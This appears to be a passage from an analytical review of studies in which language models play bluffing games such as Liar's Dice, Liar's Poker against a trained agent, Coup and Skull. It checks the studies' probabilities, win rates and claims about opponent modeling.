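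In a further test, the opponent switched from the Bluffer to the Conservative Challenger halfway through each series. The equilibrium program, which does not adapt to its opponent, won 61 of 80 games, while SAGE won 57 and the plain model won 41. SAGE's ability to adapt therefore gave it no visible advantage over a fixed strategy, even though the test was designed to reward adaptation.

### Does modeling the opponent help?

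The table suggests that a model playing Liar's Dice gains nothing from information about its opponent, but the information was often wrong. SAGE misidentified two of the six styles. It consistently took the Conservative Challenger for a random player, and its estimates of the Aggressive Challenger were confused. The listed evidence for these estimates doesn't include whether the opponent's earlier bids were true, an obvious way to tell a bluffer from an honest player.

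The estimate was much more useful in Goofspiel, a game where both players bid numbered cards for a series of prizes. There, SAGE identified all six styles correctly within ten games. The estimate alone raised the model's average payoff from 1.44 to 2.05 points per game, and removing it from the full system hurt performance more than removing the equilibrium policy. The same language model could therefore benefit from knowing its opponent's style when the estimate was accurate and the style was easy to exploit.

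Removing the estimate also leaves some reasoning about the opponent in place. The notes on past positions are largely guesses about why the opponent bid or challenged as it did. The plain model can make such guesses too, since its instructions include the bids so far.

Two rival systems that had no equilibrium policy did almost as well as SAGE. Hypothetical Minds, in which a language model guesses an opponent's strategy and revises its guesses, won 73.6% of its games. Agent-Pro, which has the model review its past failures, won the same share. This is better evidence that studying opponents can help, though neither result isolates that effect. Hypothetical Minds used about 544,000 tokens per game, 50 times as many as SAGE. Nearly 94% of them were used for the history of play, which can help a player in ways that don't involve working out what anyone thinks.

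The model with the opponent estimate also did best in direct matches against SAGE, winning 30 of 60 games, compared with 25 of 60 for the model with the equilibrium policy and 19 of 60 for the plain model. The gap between the plain model and the one with the estimate is about two standard errors, so it could be luck, but it is in the opposite direction from the results against the six fixed styles.

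Even a clear benefit would not have been evidence of theory of mind in the full sense. In one game, SAGE had two dice, and an opponent with one die had bid one 2. SAGE put a 92.5% probability on the opponent being a Conservative Challenger. It bid two 3s, which its own dice guaranteed, instead of three 3s, the highest possible bid with three dice. It predicted that the opponent would raise rather than challenge. The opponent bid three 1s, and SAGE challenged and won.

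The plan worked, but the prediction about the opponent that it depended on came from a tally of past moves, not from what the opponent believed about the model's dice. The bid was also close to equilibrium, because the policy gave two 3s almost the same probability as three 3s (29.3% against 31.3%).

### Win rates that do not match the payoffs

The results for three other systems contain an unexplained discrepancy. If every game is worth one unit, a player who wins 70% of them must gain an average of 0.40 units per game (0.70 − 0.30). The figures for SAGE and the plain model fit this rule, but these do not:

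| System | Reported win rate | Payoff implied by the win rate | Reported payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion-Agent | 72.7% | 0.454 | 0.222 |
| ReTA | 69.6% | 0.392 | 0.286 |
| EMO | 70.0% | 0.400 | 0.011 |

Suspicion-Agent has a language model reason about the opponent's intentions, ReTA has it think several moves ahead, and EMO keeps a separate model of each opponent. Suspicion-Agent and EMO are the two most worth comparing with a plain model, because both try to model the opponent.

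Chen and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. One possible explanation that fits the numbers is that many games never finished, and that these counted as zero in the payoff but were left out of the win rate. Over 360 games, EMO would then have 7 wins, 3 losses and 350 unfinished games, Suspicion-Agent 128 wins and 48 losses, and ReTA 183 wins and 80 losses. If so, EMO's 70% win rate comes from only ten games, and its average payoff mostly reflects unfinished games.

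In EMO's direct match against SAGE, the win rate and payoff agree. EMO won 43 of the 60 games, which was SAGE's heaviest defeat at Liar's Dice.

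## Liar's Poker: language models against a trained agent

Liar's Poker is similar to Liar's Dice, except that players bid on the digits in banknotes' serial numbers. Wall Street traders played it for money in the 1980s. Each held a dollar bill and looked at its eight-digit serial number, which the others couldn't see. A bid of seven 5s claims that all the players' serial numbers together contain at least seven 5s. As in Liar's Dice, the next player must either challenge or bid higher. The bidding ends when all the other players have challenged the same bid. The bidder then wins one unit from each of them if the bid is true, or pays each of them one unit if it is false.

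Dewey and colleagues tested two OpenAI language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3, on a reduced version of Liar's Poker in which each player has three digits from 1 to 3. Each model played 1,000 rounds against Solly, the program the team had trained to play the game.

### The rebid

If everyone challenges a bid, the bidder may raise it once instead of letting the players count the digits. This rule, which Liar's Dice lacks, rewards a player who can work out what a challenge reveals.

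Suppose Jack has a 1, a 2 and a 3, and bids two 1s. The bid is true if at least one of Morgan's three digits is a 1. The chance that none of them is a 1 is (2/3)³ = 8/27, so given what Jack knows, the bid has a 19/27 chance of being true, or about 70%.

Morgan challenges. If she had a 1, she would also have given the bid a 70% chance. If she has none, the bid needs two 1s in Jack's hand, which has only a 7/27 (26%) chance. Her challenge therefore suggests that she has no 1s, which would make Jack's bid false. But if all her digits are 2s and 3s, there is a 7/8 (88%) chance that she has at least one 2, so Jack can improve his odds by rebidding two 2s.

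A player with a strong hand can use the rebid as a trap. With three 3s, Jack might open with a bluff of two 2s and wait for a challenge. His rebid of three 3s is certainly true, but the switch makes his first bid look like a bluff, so Morgan may think the new bid is a bluff too.

### How Solly plays

Solly is a small neural network. It takes as input its own digits, its position at the table, and the bids and challenges so far in the round, and it outputs a probability for each legal move. Solly drops any move with a probability below 3%, to avoid rare blunders, and picks one of the rest at random according to their probabilities.

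The network learned by playing against itself. Self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The training method, which comes from a program for the board game Stratego, limits this by penalizing the network for moving too far from a reference strategy. The current strategy periodically becomes the new reference.

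Nothing from earlier rounds enters the network, so Solly can't learn an opponent's habits during a match. It responds to a bid in the way that worked against copies of itself, no matter who made the bid.

The table gives Solly's results in the two-player, three-digit game, with standard errors for its gains.

| Opponent | Rounds | Solly's win rate | Solly's gain per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
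| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 ± 3 units |
| Program that follows a simple rule | 1,000 | 58% | 16 ± 3 units |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 ± 3 units |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 units |
| Programs trained to beat Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 units |

### Against elite human players

The human opponents came from a group of seven who had played Liar's Poker on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s, often for thousands of dollars. Five of them played 20 rounds each of the three-digit game. In a larger two-player version, with five digits from 1 to 5, Solly won 55 of 100 rounds. The 100 rounds played in each version are too few to show who is better.

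Dewey and colleagues say that Solly reached an elite human level, which is fair if they mean only that they found no clear difference. They also say in their summary that Solly won over half its hands in both two-player and multi-player games, but it won only 48% in the two-player, three-digit game. Solly had some weaknesses, as the last line of the table shows, but each person had just 20 rounds to find them.

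One of the human players, the former trader and poker author Aaron Brown, describes the experience in a newspaper column, *What I learned playing liar's poker against AI* (Brown, 2026). He discloses that he knows the researchers. He writes that good human players try to force hard decisions on others, while Solly was passive and often made bids that meant almost nothing. He adds that it tended to push people up to bids it could then challenge.

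In the three-digit game, an opening bid of two 3s forces the next player either to challenge or to claim three of some digit, which is likely to be true only if that player holds at least two of it. Solly often opened with a bid that left the next player more room to bid, which the humans in the study considered a mistake. It also used the rebid in about 33% of the three-player rounds, compared with about 8% for each human.

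Brown found Solly unbeatable with a strong hand but poor with moderate and weak ones. The two-player results fit this description. Solly won every round with three of a kind but only 34% of rounds with three different digits, the weakest kind of hand, while the humans won 40% with such hands. In the three-player game, however, Solly won 62% of rounds with the weakest hands and the humans won 50%. Solly's figures for these hands each come from about 20 rounds, because a player gets three different digits in two rounds out of nine.

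### How the language models lost

GPT-4.1 and o3 received the rules and, at the start of each round, their own digits and a reminder of the permitted responses. After each round, the program reported the total count, the winner, and whether the win came from a bid or a challenge. A model could subtract its own count from the total to work out Solly's count, and so whether Solly had been bluffing. This information accumulated until the researchers cleared it, every 100 rounds. The models therefore had much more evidence about Solly's habits than Solly had about theirs.

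Against GPT-4.1, Solly got 83% of its wins by making a true bid that the model challenged. GPT-4.1 got only 34% of its wins that way and the rest by challenging a false bid. Against o3, true bids accounted for 70% of Solly's wins and 53% of o3's.

Every two-player round ends when one player challenges the other's bid. Combining these shares with the win rates gives the number of rounds each opponent ended with a challenge and how often those challenges were right.

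| Solly's opponent | Rounds that ended with the opponent's challenge | Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 35% |
| o3 | 60% | 35% |
| Elite human players | 40% | 50% |
| Programs trained to beat Solly | 42% | 62% |

GPT-4.1 lost about 500 rounds by challenging a true bid and about 100 by making a false one. GPT-4.1 and o3 challenged with the same accuracy, but o3 ended fewer rounds with a challenge and bid more often. Both models' final bids were true slightly more often than the humans', so overbidding was not their main problem.

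Some of the failed challenges may still have been the best moves available. But the programs trained to beat Solly were right in 62% of their challenges, so an opponent that knew how Solly played could choose much better moments to challenge. The humans' 50% is less certain because it comes from only 40 challenges, with a standard error of 8 points.

### Bidding by a fixed rule

Dewey and colleagues blame the losses on how the models chose their moves. Both based their bids on the probabilities of the unknown digits, made the same bid whenever the position was the same, and generally assumed nobody was bluffing. They also did not adapt over the session. o3's reasoning included expected values, while GPT-4.1 was vague about probability and didn't report the calculations it needed. The researchers think this difference explains why o3 did better.

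The simple program in the results table plays in much the same way. It calculates its chance of winning with each possible move from its own digits alone, ignoring what an opponent's bids reveal, and always picks the move with the highest expected value. It won 42% of its rounds against Solly, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 and 45% for o3. Neither difference is large enough to rule out luck. The two language models wrote out their reasoning but got about the same results as the program.

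A fixed rule makes a player easy to read. Suppose Jack has two 2s and a 3. A bid of three 2s is true if Morgan has at least one 2, which has a probability of 19/27, or 70%. A bid of four 2s is true if Morgan has at least two, which has a probability of 7/27, or 26%. If Jack makes only bids that are more likely to be true than false, he will stop at three 2s. With a single 2, he would have stopped at two. So when he bids three 2s, Morgan can infer that he has at least two of them.

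If Morgan also has two 2s, she can now be certain that a bid of four 2s is true, although it had only a 26% chance based on her own digits alone. If she has one 2, she knows that Jack's bid is true. A player who considered only her own digits would also have given his bid a 26% chance of being true, and would have made a challenge that was certain to lose.

To avoid being read, a player has to make some bids that the hand doesn't support. These bluffs work especially well against an opponent who believes every bid. Suppose Jack has no 2s and opens with two 2s, while Morgan has exactly two. She concludes that he must have at least one and bids three 2s, thinking that she can't lose. When Jack challenges, Morgan still thinks her bid is true, so she sees no reason to rebid, and Jack wins.

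### Ignoring bids or believing them

A player who ignores bids challenges too many true ones, while a player who believes them challenges too few false ones and makes bad raises based on other players' bluffs. The diagnosis attributes both habits to the models, since it compares them to a program that uses only its own digits but also describes them as taking opponents' bids as honest.

The language models' results against Solly look more like those of players who ignored bids than of players who trusted them. GPT-4.1 lost about five times as many rounds by challenging true bids as by making false ones, which would not be expected if it had taken Solly's bids as honest. The pattern is weaker for o3, whose ratio was a little over two to one.

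GPT-4.1 also never used the rebid in 1,000 rounds, which fits a player who learns nothing from other players' moves. When Jack had a 1, a 2 and a 3, his own digits made two 2s no more likely to be true than the two 1s he had already bid. The rebid of two 2s was attractive only because of what he inferred from Morgan's challenge. The model may have overlooked the option, but the researchers had explicitly told it to play with the rebid rule.

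Some elite players also faced o3, for 50 rounds in total. The researchers told them only that it was a different program from Solly, though its long response times may have revealed its identity. The humans did better than they had against Solly, and Dewey and colleagues suspect they would have improved further with more rounds, once they had adapted to o3's fixed strategy.

### When one o3 reads another

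The researchers also put Solly at a table with two copies of o3. One copy gained 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. The researchers call both copies "the second o3 model", but their explanation identifies the winner as the one that played just before Solly. Play therefore went from Solly to the losing copy, then to the winning copy, and back to Solly.

According to Dewey and colleagues, the winner gained because the other copy's bids revealed its hand. Jack's example shows how this could work. Three players hold nine digits in total, six of which any one player can't see. If a player has two 2s, there is a 65% chance that the unseen digits include at least two more, and a 32% chance that they include at least three more. A player who needs better than even odds will therefore bid four 2s but not five. With only one 2, he wouldn't bid four.

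Suppose that the first o3 bids four 2s, and the next o3 also has two. Using only its own digits, the next o3 would give five 2s a 32% chance. But if it takes the bid as a sign that the other copy has at least two 2s, there are at least four between them, and one more will do. That 2 could be the bidder's remaining digit or any of Solly's three:

P(at least five 2s) = 1 − (6/7 × 8/27) ≈ 75%

Here 6/7 is the chance that the first o3 has exactly two 2s, given that it has at least two, and 8/27 is the chance that Solly has no 2s. The raise that looked bad is now a good one.

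Solly received the same bid, but it had learned in training to respond to copies of itself, whose bids reveal less. A player able to learn during the match could have noticed how honest o3's bids were.

Dewey and colleagues suggest "a subtle form of collusion" between the two copies, since both followed the same strategy, but "collusion" is misleading. Together, the two copies gained only 3 units per 100 rounds, so the loser's loss nearly equalled the winner's profit. Neither had to know that the other was o3, or intend to help it.

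Even if the winner learned nothing from the losing copy's bids, the losing copy could have lost because it always had to respond to Solly, whose bids were harder to interpret and sometimes bluffs. No seating arrangement of two identical players and Solly can separate these two effects. Replacing one copy of o3 with a player whose bids reveal less would help to distinguish them.

Luck is a third possibility. The researchers call the test preliminary and don't give the number of hands played, saying only that it was limited. In their three-player match against humans, the standard error after 100 rounds was 15 units per 100 rounds, as large as the winning copy's gain.

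If the explanation is right, o3 used another player's bids to estimate hidden digits, a useful first-order inference that the simple program never makes. In that case, o3 didn't consistently ignore bids, even if it did so against Solly.

### What the written reasoning can show

The claim that the models ignored bluffing rests largely on what the models wrote. Dewey and colleagues inspected the models' responses and, where possible, summaries of their reasoning. A summary may leave out reasoning about bluffing that affected the move. A model may also write that it is calculating probabilities and then choose a move that doesn't follow from the calculation.

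In ordinary poker, a language model's actions can differ from its reasoning. Lin et al. call this a "knowing–doing" gap in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* and identify it as one of three recurring flaws, along with reliance on rules of thumb and misunderstandings of fact. Duan and colleagues found that a similar fault was the most common one in GPT-4's turns in GTBench.

The moves are better evidence. The unused rebid, the low challenge accuracy and the similarity to the simple program's results suggest that the models made little use of what Solly's moves revealed. They don't show that the models never considered a bluff. A model might have challenged a true bid because it overestimated the chance of a bluff.

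An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping a model's digits and the current bid the same while changing the opponent's record. In one version, the opponent's hand would have supported all its earlier bids, and in the other, many of them would have been bluffs. A model that took bluffing into account should challenge more often in the second version. Asking it to estimate how many 2s the opponent has would show whether its belief had also changed.

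Comparing win rates in the first and last 20 rounds of each 100-round session would test the claim about adaptation more directly than the written reasoning can. But a flat win rate would not prove that the models can't adapt, because Solly mixes its moves at random, which makes its habits hard to learn from a few dozen rounds. Separately, researchers have tried giving models notes or a longer memory in poker.

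### Newer models, with and without Solly's policy

Dewey and colleagues later tested four models that were current in early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each played 200 rounds without help against Solly, and all four lost.

With so few rounds, the standard error of a result is about 7 units per 100 rounds, so a loss as large as o3's earlier 9 units would not be clear evidence that a model was weaker than Solly. The four losses together are stronger evidence, because four players exactly as good as Solly would all lose by chance only about one time in 16. At least some of these models were therefore probably still worse than a small network trained for this one game.

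The losses don't show why the newer models lost, since a model that reads bids well but bluffs too rarely could also lose to Solly. The diagnosis came from the play and reasoning of GPT-4.1 and o3, so applying it to the newer models would require the same kind of evidence, such as their challenge accuracy and how they used the rebid.

The researchers then gave the models Solly's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its moves, as a guide. Most of them did better and used fewer tokens. An earlier version of the study, *Outbidding and Outbluffing Elite Humans*, had connected Solly to language models through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give a model access to outside programs.

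An improvement of this kind is weak evidence of theory of mind. A model that copied Solly's probabilities would play the same strategy as Solly and break even on average, so a losing model could improve just by following the guide, without thinking about its opponent. The lower token use fits this explanation, because a model that follows a recommendation has less to work out. To beat Solly consistently, a model would have to do more than follow the guide. The programs trained to beat Solly show that a gain of at least 12 units per 100 rounds was possible.

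The comparison between play with and without help is also uncertain. If both results come from 200 rounds, the standard error of the difference is about 10 units per 100 rounds, so an individual model would have to improve by about 20 units per 100 rounds for luck to be an unlikely explanation. But the result is consistent with the gain from an equilibrium policy in Liar's Dice.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) leaves more of the decision to the language model by giving it advice written by human poker experts instead of a trained program's probabilities. On each turn, an ordinary program analyzes the position and selects only the relevant advice, which limits the model to choosing among reasonable moves.

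Li and colleagues report that neither the rules nor the language models played well alone, but the combination could compete with programs that had taken millions of hours of computing to train. The rules alone were not a strong strategy, so the model must have contributed something, perhaps a better estimate of what the opponent had or just better judgment about which advice fit the position.

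## Coup: six models at one table

Any of five opponents can challenge a bluff in six-player Coup, compared with only one in two-player Liar's Poker. In Imran's study, which appears to be the only published one of language models playing Coup, the players could also talk to each other in some games.

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. They played 53 games. In the games with talk, a model could attach a public message to its move to explain the move, support a bluff or taunt the others. In the silent games, the players saw only each other's moves. Imran doesn't say how many games of each kind there were.

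She says each table had six different models, but one game she quotes has two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That game may come from a separate set in which a model played against itself.

### Wins, bluffs and challenges

The two GPT-5 models won the most, with and without talk, according to Imran's summary. She also writes that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to beat GPT-5 mini in the silent games, and that upset wins by Flash and Sonnet 4 were not uncommon. With talk, the models' ranking roughly matched their general reasoning ability.

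If half of the games were silent and all six models were equally good, each would win about four of the silent games. A model would need about eight wins to be two standard errors above that. The gap between Flash and GPT-5 mini could easily be luck.

Every model bluffed. Sonnet 4 had the highest underlying tendency to bluff, while the GPT-5 and Gemini models got away with more of their bluffs than the Claude models did. Opus 4 did worst, with no successful bluffs in the games with talk and few in the silent games. This is more surprising the more often it bluffed, but Imran's text doesn't give that number. If half of all bluffs normally succeed, the chance that a player's bluffs all fail is one in eight for three bluffs and one in 256 for eight.

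Imran counts a bluff as successful if nobody challenges it, even if nobody believes it. In the game with two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one copy claimed an Assassin it didn't have and attacked the player with the most coins. The other copy considered that the claim might be false, but left it unchallenged because the attack hurt its own main target.

GPT-5 had the highest success rate in challenges. Imran takes a high rate as a sign that a model can count cards or predict what others hold, though she notes that the rate doesn't measure how readily a model challenges. GPT-5 may have scored well partly because it was selective. Imran quotes three of its decisions about whether to challenge, and in each one it had one card left and chose not to.

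Caution often makes sense in Coup. A challenger risks losing a card to weaken one opponent, which helps all the other players too, so it is usually better if somebody else takes the risk. Imran goes too far in saying that a successful challenge brings the challenger no personal benefit, since a player who exposes a false Captain keeps the coins that the Captain would have stolen.

How the program handled challenges also affects the rates. When several players wanted to challenge the same claim, it picked one at random and ignored the others. In one game, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both wanted to challenge a true claim. The program picked Opus, which lost a card, and did not count Sonnet's identical mistake.

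Failed challenges were the most common cause of elimination. Wrong challenges also did the most damage to GPT-4.1 and o3 in Liar's Poker against Solly.

### What public talk changed

Bluffs succeeded 7.4% more often in the silent games. Imran doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, or how many bluffs it is based on. If it is in percentage points, and each kind of game had 130 bluffs, about half of them successful, the standard error of the difference would be about six points, so the result could be luck. A gap of this size would need about 365 bluffs in each kind of game to reach two standard errors.

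Some of Imran's explanations conflict. She reports that failed bluffs were far more common with talk, and concludes that talk made the players more honest. But failed bluffs are still bluffs, and talk didn't consistently change how often players bluffed. She also reports that games with talk lasted one or two rounds longer. In one passage, she takes this as a sign that talk made players less aggressive. In another, she suggests that players were more conservative when they couldn't talk, which would have made the silent games longer.

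Talk may have helped the players tell true claims from false ones, as Imran also suggests. They would then have challenged fewer true claims and caught more false ones, which would explain why failed challenges accounted for a smaller share of eliminations in games with talk and why bluffs succeeded less often. Imran adds that with talk, coups and assassinations eliminated more players than misjudged challenges and bluffs did, except in the case of Opus. This is possible even though failed bluffs became more common, as long as failed challenges fell by more than failed bluffs rose.

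The players revealed a lot about their cards. After exchanging cards, Gemini 2.5 Pro told the table that it was keeping a Duke and a Contessa. In another game it lost a challenge and announced, "Since both of my cards are Assassins, I'll lose one of them." Anyone who believed this knew that its remaining card was an Assassin, and could safely challenge its claim to any other card until it drew a new one. Sonnet 4 revealed much less and spent far more of its messages taunting its opponents.

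Talking may also have helped the models remember their plans. A model couldn't see its own earlier reasoning, but public messages stayed in the record, so a model that announced a plan could read it again on its next turn, and so could its opponents. When the models could talk, attacks concentrated slightly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Imran singles out for revealing its plans, though she says it's unclear why the attacks shifted.

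Checking the game logs could settle part of this. If talk made claims easier to judge, players should have challenged a smaller share of true claims and a larger share of false ones. If it only made players more willing to challenge, both shares should have risen.

### A claim is also evidence

Only the GPT-5 models calculated probabilities in the reasoning they logged, and Imran didn't check whether the calculations were right. The examples she quotes include four of these calculations.

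At the end of one game, GPT-5 had one card, an Assassin. Its last opponent, GPT-5 mini, also had one card and claimed to be the Duke to take three coins. GPT-5 counted ten face-up cards, including all the Captains and Ambassadors. The other five were three Dukes, a Contessa and its own Assassin, so it calculated a 75% chance that GPT-5 mini had a Duke.

This is correct as a card count, but it leaves out the evidence from the claim itself. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) describes a program that advises Coup players. For most claims, the program assumes that a player who has the card is about 5.7 times as likely to claim it as a player who doesn't. Multiplying the card-count odds of 3 to 1 by 5.7 gives about 17 to 1, or a 94% chance that the player has the card.

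The difference didn't matter, because GPT-5 could win whatever the card was. GPT-5 had six coins and needed only one more for a coup. GPT-5 mini would have five after its tax, too few to coup first. It could claim an Assassin or a Captain, but GPT-5 would know the claim was false. GPT-5 wrote out most of this plan and let the tax pass. The plan was excellent, but it didn't depend on what GPT-5 mini had or thought.

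In another game, GPT-5 had only a Contessa left when an opponent claimed an Ambassador. It put the chance that a random two-card hand includes an Ambassador at about 37%. That is the right figure for the full deck of 15 cards:

P(at least one Ambassador) = 1 − (12/15 × 11/14) ≈ 37%

But GPT-5 knew at least two cards that the opponent couldn't have, its own Contessa and the card it had already lost. Neither was an Ambassador, so all three Ambassadors were among the other 13 cards, and the chance that the opponent held at least one was 1 − (10/13 × 9/12), or 42%.

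The opponent had also claimed a Captain earlier. GPT-5 wrote that this wasn't strong evidence against an Ambassador, but it could have been strong evidence. If the opponent did have a Captain and hadn't changed cards, only the other card could be an Ambassador, which would lower the chance to 3 in 12, or 25%.

The table compares all four estimates with a count of the cards the model couldn't see, and with the same count after applying Huynh's ratio to the claim.

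| Model and claim | Model's estimate | Card count | Card count and claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Duke | 75% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5, Ambassador | 37% | 42% | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini, Duke | 27% | 30% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini, Ambassador | 49% | 49% | 85% |

The last column is only an illustration, because Huynh chose the ratio for a general-purpose program and did not measure it in these models. If the opponent in the second row bluffed more often, and was only 1.7 times as likely to claim an Ambassador with the card as without it, the chance would be about 55% instead of 81%. But all four estimates are at or slightly below the card count, so the claim did not raise any of them.

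The omission may have affected the last decision. GPT-5 mini calculated a 49% chance that its opponent had an Ambassador and challenged, partly because it thought the odds were slightly in its favor. It noticed that the same opponent had earlier claimed a Captain and a Duke, but dismissed this as "could be true or a layered bluff". A player with two cards can't have three characters at once, so either one of the claims was false or the opponent had changed cards. This was a good reason for suspicion, and more relevant than a one-point advantage in the card count.

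### Five responses to one Duke

In the most useful example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as player 6, had one card left and truthfully claimed a Duke, and the other five models judged the claim.

| Model | Own cards | Main reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Captain, Assassin | Players have already shown a Duke three times | Challenge |
| Claude Opus 4 | Captain, Ambassador | Two other players have shown Dukes | Challenge |
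| GPT-5 | Ambassador | Those Dukes went back into the deck | Let it pass |
| GPT-5 mini | Captain | A failed challenge is likely and would eliminate it | Let it pass |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Duke | A failed challenge would eliminate it | Let it pass |

GPT-5 mini gave player 6 a 27% chance of having the Duke, then mistakenly put its chance of losing a challenge at 73%. A challenge loses only if the claim is true, so by its own estimate the chance of losing was 27%. Its decision was still sensible. The wrong figure happens to be close to the 71% chance of losing that comes from taking player 6's claim into account.

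Imran praises the GPT-5 models for weighing the risk to themselves against the benefit of a challenge, and faults the Claude models for not doing so. She is right about this, but it is harder to say which models were right about the cards. If player 6 had drawn a card after the others returned their Dukes to the deck, it might have picked one up, as GPT-5's reasoning suggests. But if it had kept the same card since the deal, that card could not have been one of the Dukes the others showed, which supports the Claude models.

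Opus could see two cards in its own hand and four face up, none of them Dukes. By a simple count, player 6 had a 3 in 9 chance of having a Duke, or 33%. If two other players had each been dealt a Duke and player 6 had never drawn a card, the chance would be 1 in 7, or 14%. Applying Huynh's ratio to the claim raises these chances to 74% and 49%. Even in the case that favors Opus, the challenge was about an even bet, but Opus called it "highly unlikely" that player 6 had the Duke.

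Sonnet made a plainer mistake when it reasoned that all three Dukes had probably passed through the deck because players had shown a Duke three times. The same card can come back and be shown again. Sonnet itself had shown one of the three, although it wrote about Duke activity "from other players".

In this position, the cards in the players' hands, the lost cards and the deck add up to 14, one fewer than a full set. Either the program dropped a card or the display was wrong.

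### Bluffs that cost more than they save

Opus's failed bluffs were often false claims to have a Captain, made to block another player from stealing its coins even when the odds were poor. Imran attributes this to "heightened fear/risk aversion to losing coins". A simpler description is that Opus overvalued two coins relative to a card.

Judging by the price of a coup, a card is worth very roughly seven coins. If c is the chance that somebody challenges, a false block saves two coins with probability 1 − c and loses a card with probability c. It breaks even when

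2(1 − c) = 7c

which gives c = 2/9, or 22%. With five opponents, the chance of a challenge reaches that level if each of them challenges independently only 5% of the time.

In the example Imran quotes, Opus predicted that the other players would hesitate to challenge because several challenges had already failed, and that they would find a Captain plausible because some were still in play. Sonnet challenged anyway and was right, although it wasn't the player stealing and had only one card left.

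The same game casts doubt on the reasoning behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's false Contessa. That reasoning was that an attacker with one card left wouldn't risk a challenge, but Sonnet took that risk against Opus. The reasoning also covered only the attacker, though any player may challenge a block.

It also assumed that a failed bluff would lose only one card, the same as accepting the assassination. Under the usual rules, according to Dized's *Coup Frequently Asked Questions*, a player caught falsely claiming a Contessa loses one card for the challenge and another to the assassination. A player with two cards would therefore risk immediate elimination to save one card, while a player with one card left would risk nothing extra, because accepting the assassination would also eliminate them.

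Imran's version may not have followed the usual rule. Under the rules published with the study, a player who can't show the claimed character loses a card, but the rules don't specify whether the assassination then goes ahead. Gemini's comparison is correct if the assassination is cancelled or if Gemini had only one card, so it isn't clearly an error.

### How far to trust the ranking

Imran warns that luck seemed to be the largest factor in who won, and suggests this was because Coup was too easy for the models. But luck could matter just as much if all six models were equally weak players. To show that the game was too easy, she would need to compare the models with strong human players or a strong program.

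The win rates are also a poor measure of bluffing. Khoj's *LLM Coup*, the page for the study's code, lists among the game's drawbacks that a player can get fairly far by playing honestly. Imran's other measure, the number of rounds a player lasts, uses all six players' results in each game, not just the winner's. But a player can last many rounds by avoiding risks and attracting little attention, and still be unlikely to win.

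Imran concludes that reasoning models won more often and modeled their opponents better. She doesn't say which of the six are reasoning models, and with so few models, one or two could account for a difference between the groups. The models also knew Coup from training, which makes it even harder to attribute the results to their reasoning during the game.

GPT-5's first place has some outside support. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a tournament in which seven language models played Werewolf, a game where hidden wolves try to talk the villagers into eliminating one another. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games in the tournament. Werewolf depends much more on talk than Coup does, so the result is better evidence of GPT-5's general strength at games of deception than of its skill at judging claims about cards.

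A ranking can also change when the rules do. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* reports 146 games of So Long Sucker, a game of alliances and betrayal, among four models. In games where the models could talk, a Gemini model won 9% of the time when each player had three chips and 90% when each had seven. OpenAI's GPT-OSS fell from 67% to 10% over the same change.

Other recent work on Coup has used ordinary programs. *Strategy Masking* (2025) studies lying in agents that learn the game by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Huynh's program uses the moves everyone has seen to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and normally advises challenging a Duke claim only when that estimate is below 25%. Imran wants a numerical test of how accurate the models' reasoning is, and a program like Huynh's could provide one by scoring every challenge against the information available at the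 time. It would first need realistic bluffing rates for the models, which researchers could measure from the game logs.

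## Skull and Liar's Bar: bluffing with face-down pieces

In Skull and Liar's Bar, players bluff about face-down pieces. In Liar's Bar, a video game that researchers have adapted for language models, a player puts down cards and says what they are, and may lie. In Skull, players lay discs without saying what they are, then bid on how many they will turn over.

### Misleading without a false statement

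Suppose Jack lays a skull and bids one, hoping that Morgan will outbid him and turn it over. If she does, he has deceived her without telling her anything about his disc, since he only offered to turn over one disc.

Jack's bid is more like an offer than a claim, because nobody can dispute a bid in Skull and he has to carry it out himself if the others pass. He hopes that someone will outbid him. A bid can also be read as a claim. The University of Idaho Library's catalog entry for the game, *Skull*, describes players who outbid each other as "saying they can turn even more cards face up". On that reading, Jack's bid was false, because he would have had to start with his own skull.

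Declarations about face-down cards are easier to judge. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses Bluff, a two-player card game with the same kind of declaration as Liar's Bar, and labels a play deceptive if at least one card doesn't match the claimed rank. Researchers who counted only false declarations would find no deception in Skull.

In Liar's Bar, researchers can count false claims and right and wrong challenges exactly, which they can't do in Skull. But a player who has run out of matching cards can only lie or challenge, so how often a player lies while still holding matching cards is a better measure of willingness to bluff. Counting false claims also misses honest plays meant to look like bluffs and draw a challenge.

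Skull tests whether a player can mislead others solely through what they infer. Unlike Liar's Bar, it also produces a record of what the highest bidder believes. After turning over her own discs, she chooses whose disc to turn over next, and this choice suggests who she thinks has laid a rose.

### A decision in Skull

Suppose Morgan, Jack and Nina have each laid one disc, and Morgan's is a rose. If each opponent's disc has a 1/4 chance of being a skull, Morgan has a 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 chance, or about 56%, of turning over all three without revealing a skull.

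Morgan bids one, and Jack raises to two. Suppose players raise 60% of the time when they have laid a rose and 30% of the time when they have laid a skull. By Bayes' rule,

P(Jack has a rose, given the raise) = (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30) ≈ 86%

The chance that Nina has a rose is still 75%, so Morgan's chance of turning over all three discs rises to 0.86 × 0.75, or about 64%.

The raise is good news only if Jack raises more often with a rose. The table shows how Morgan's chance changes with his habits.

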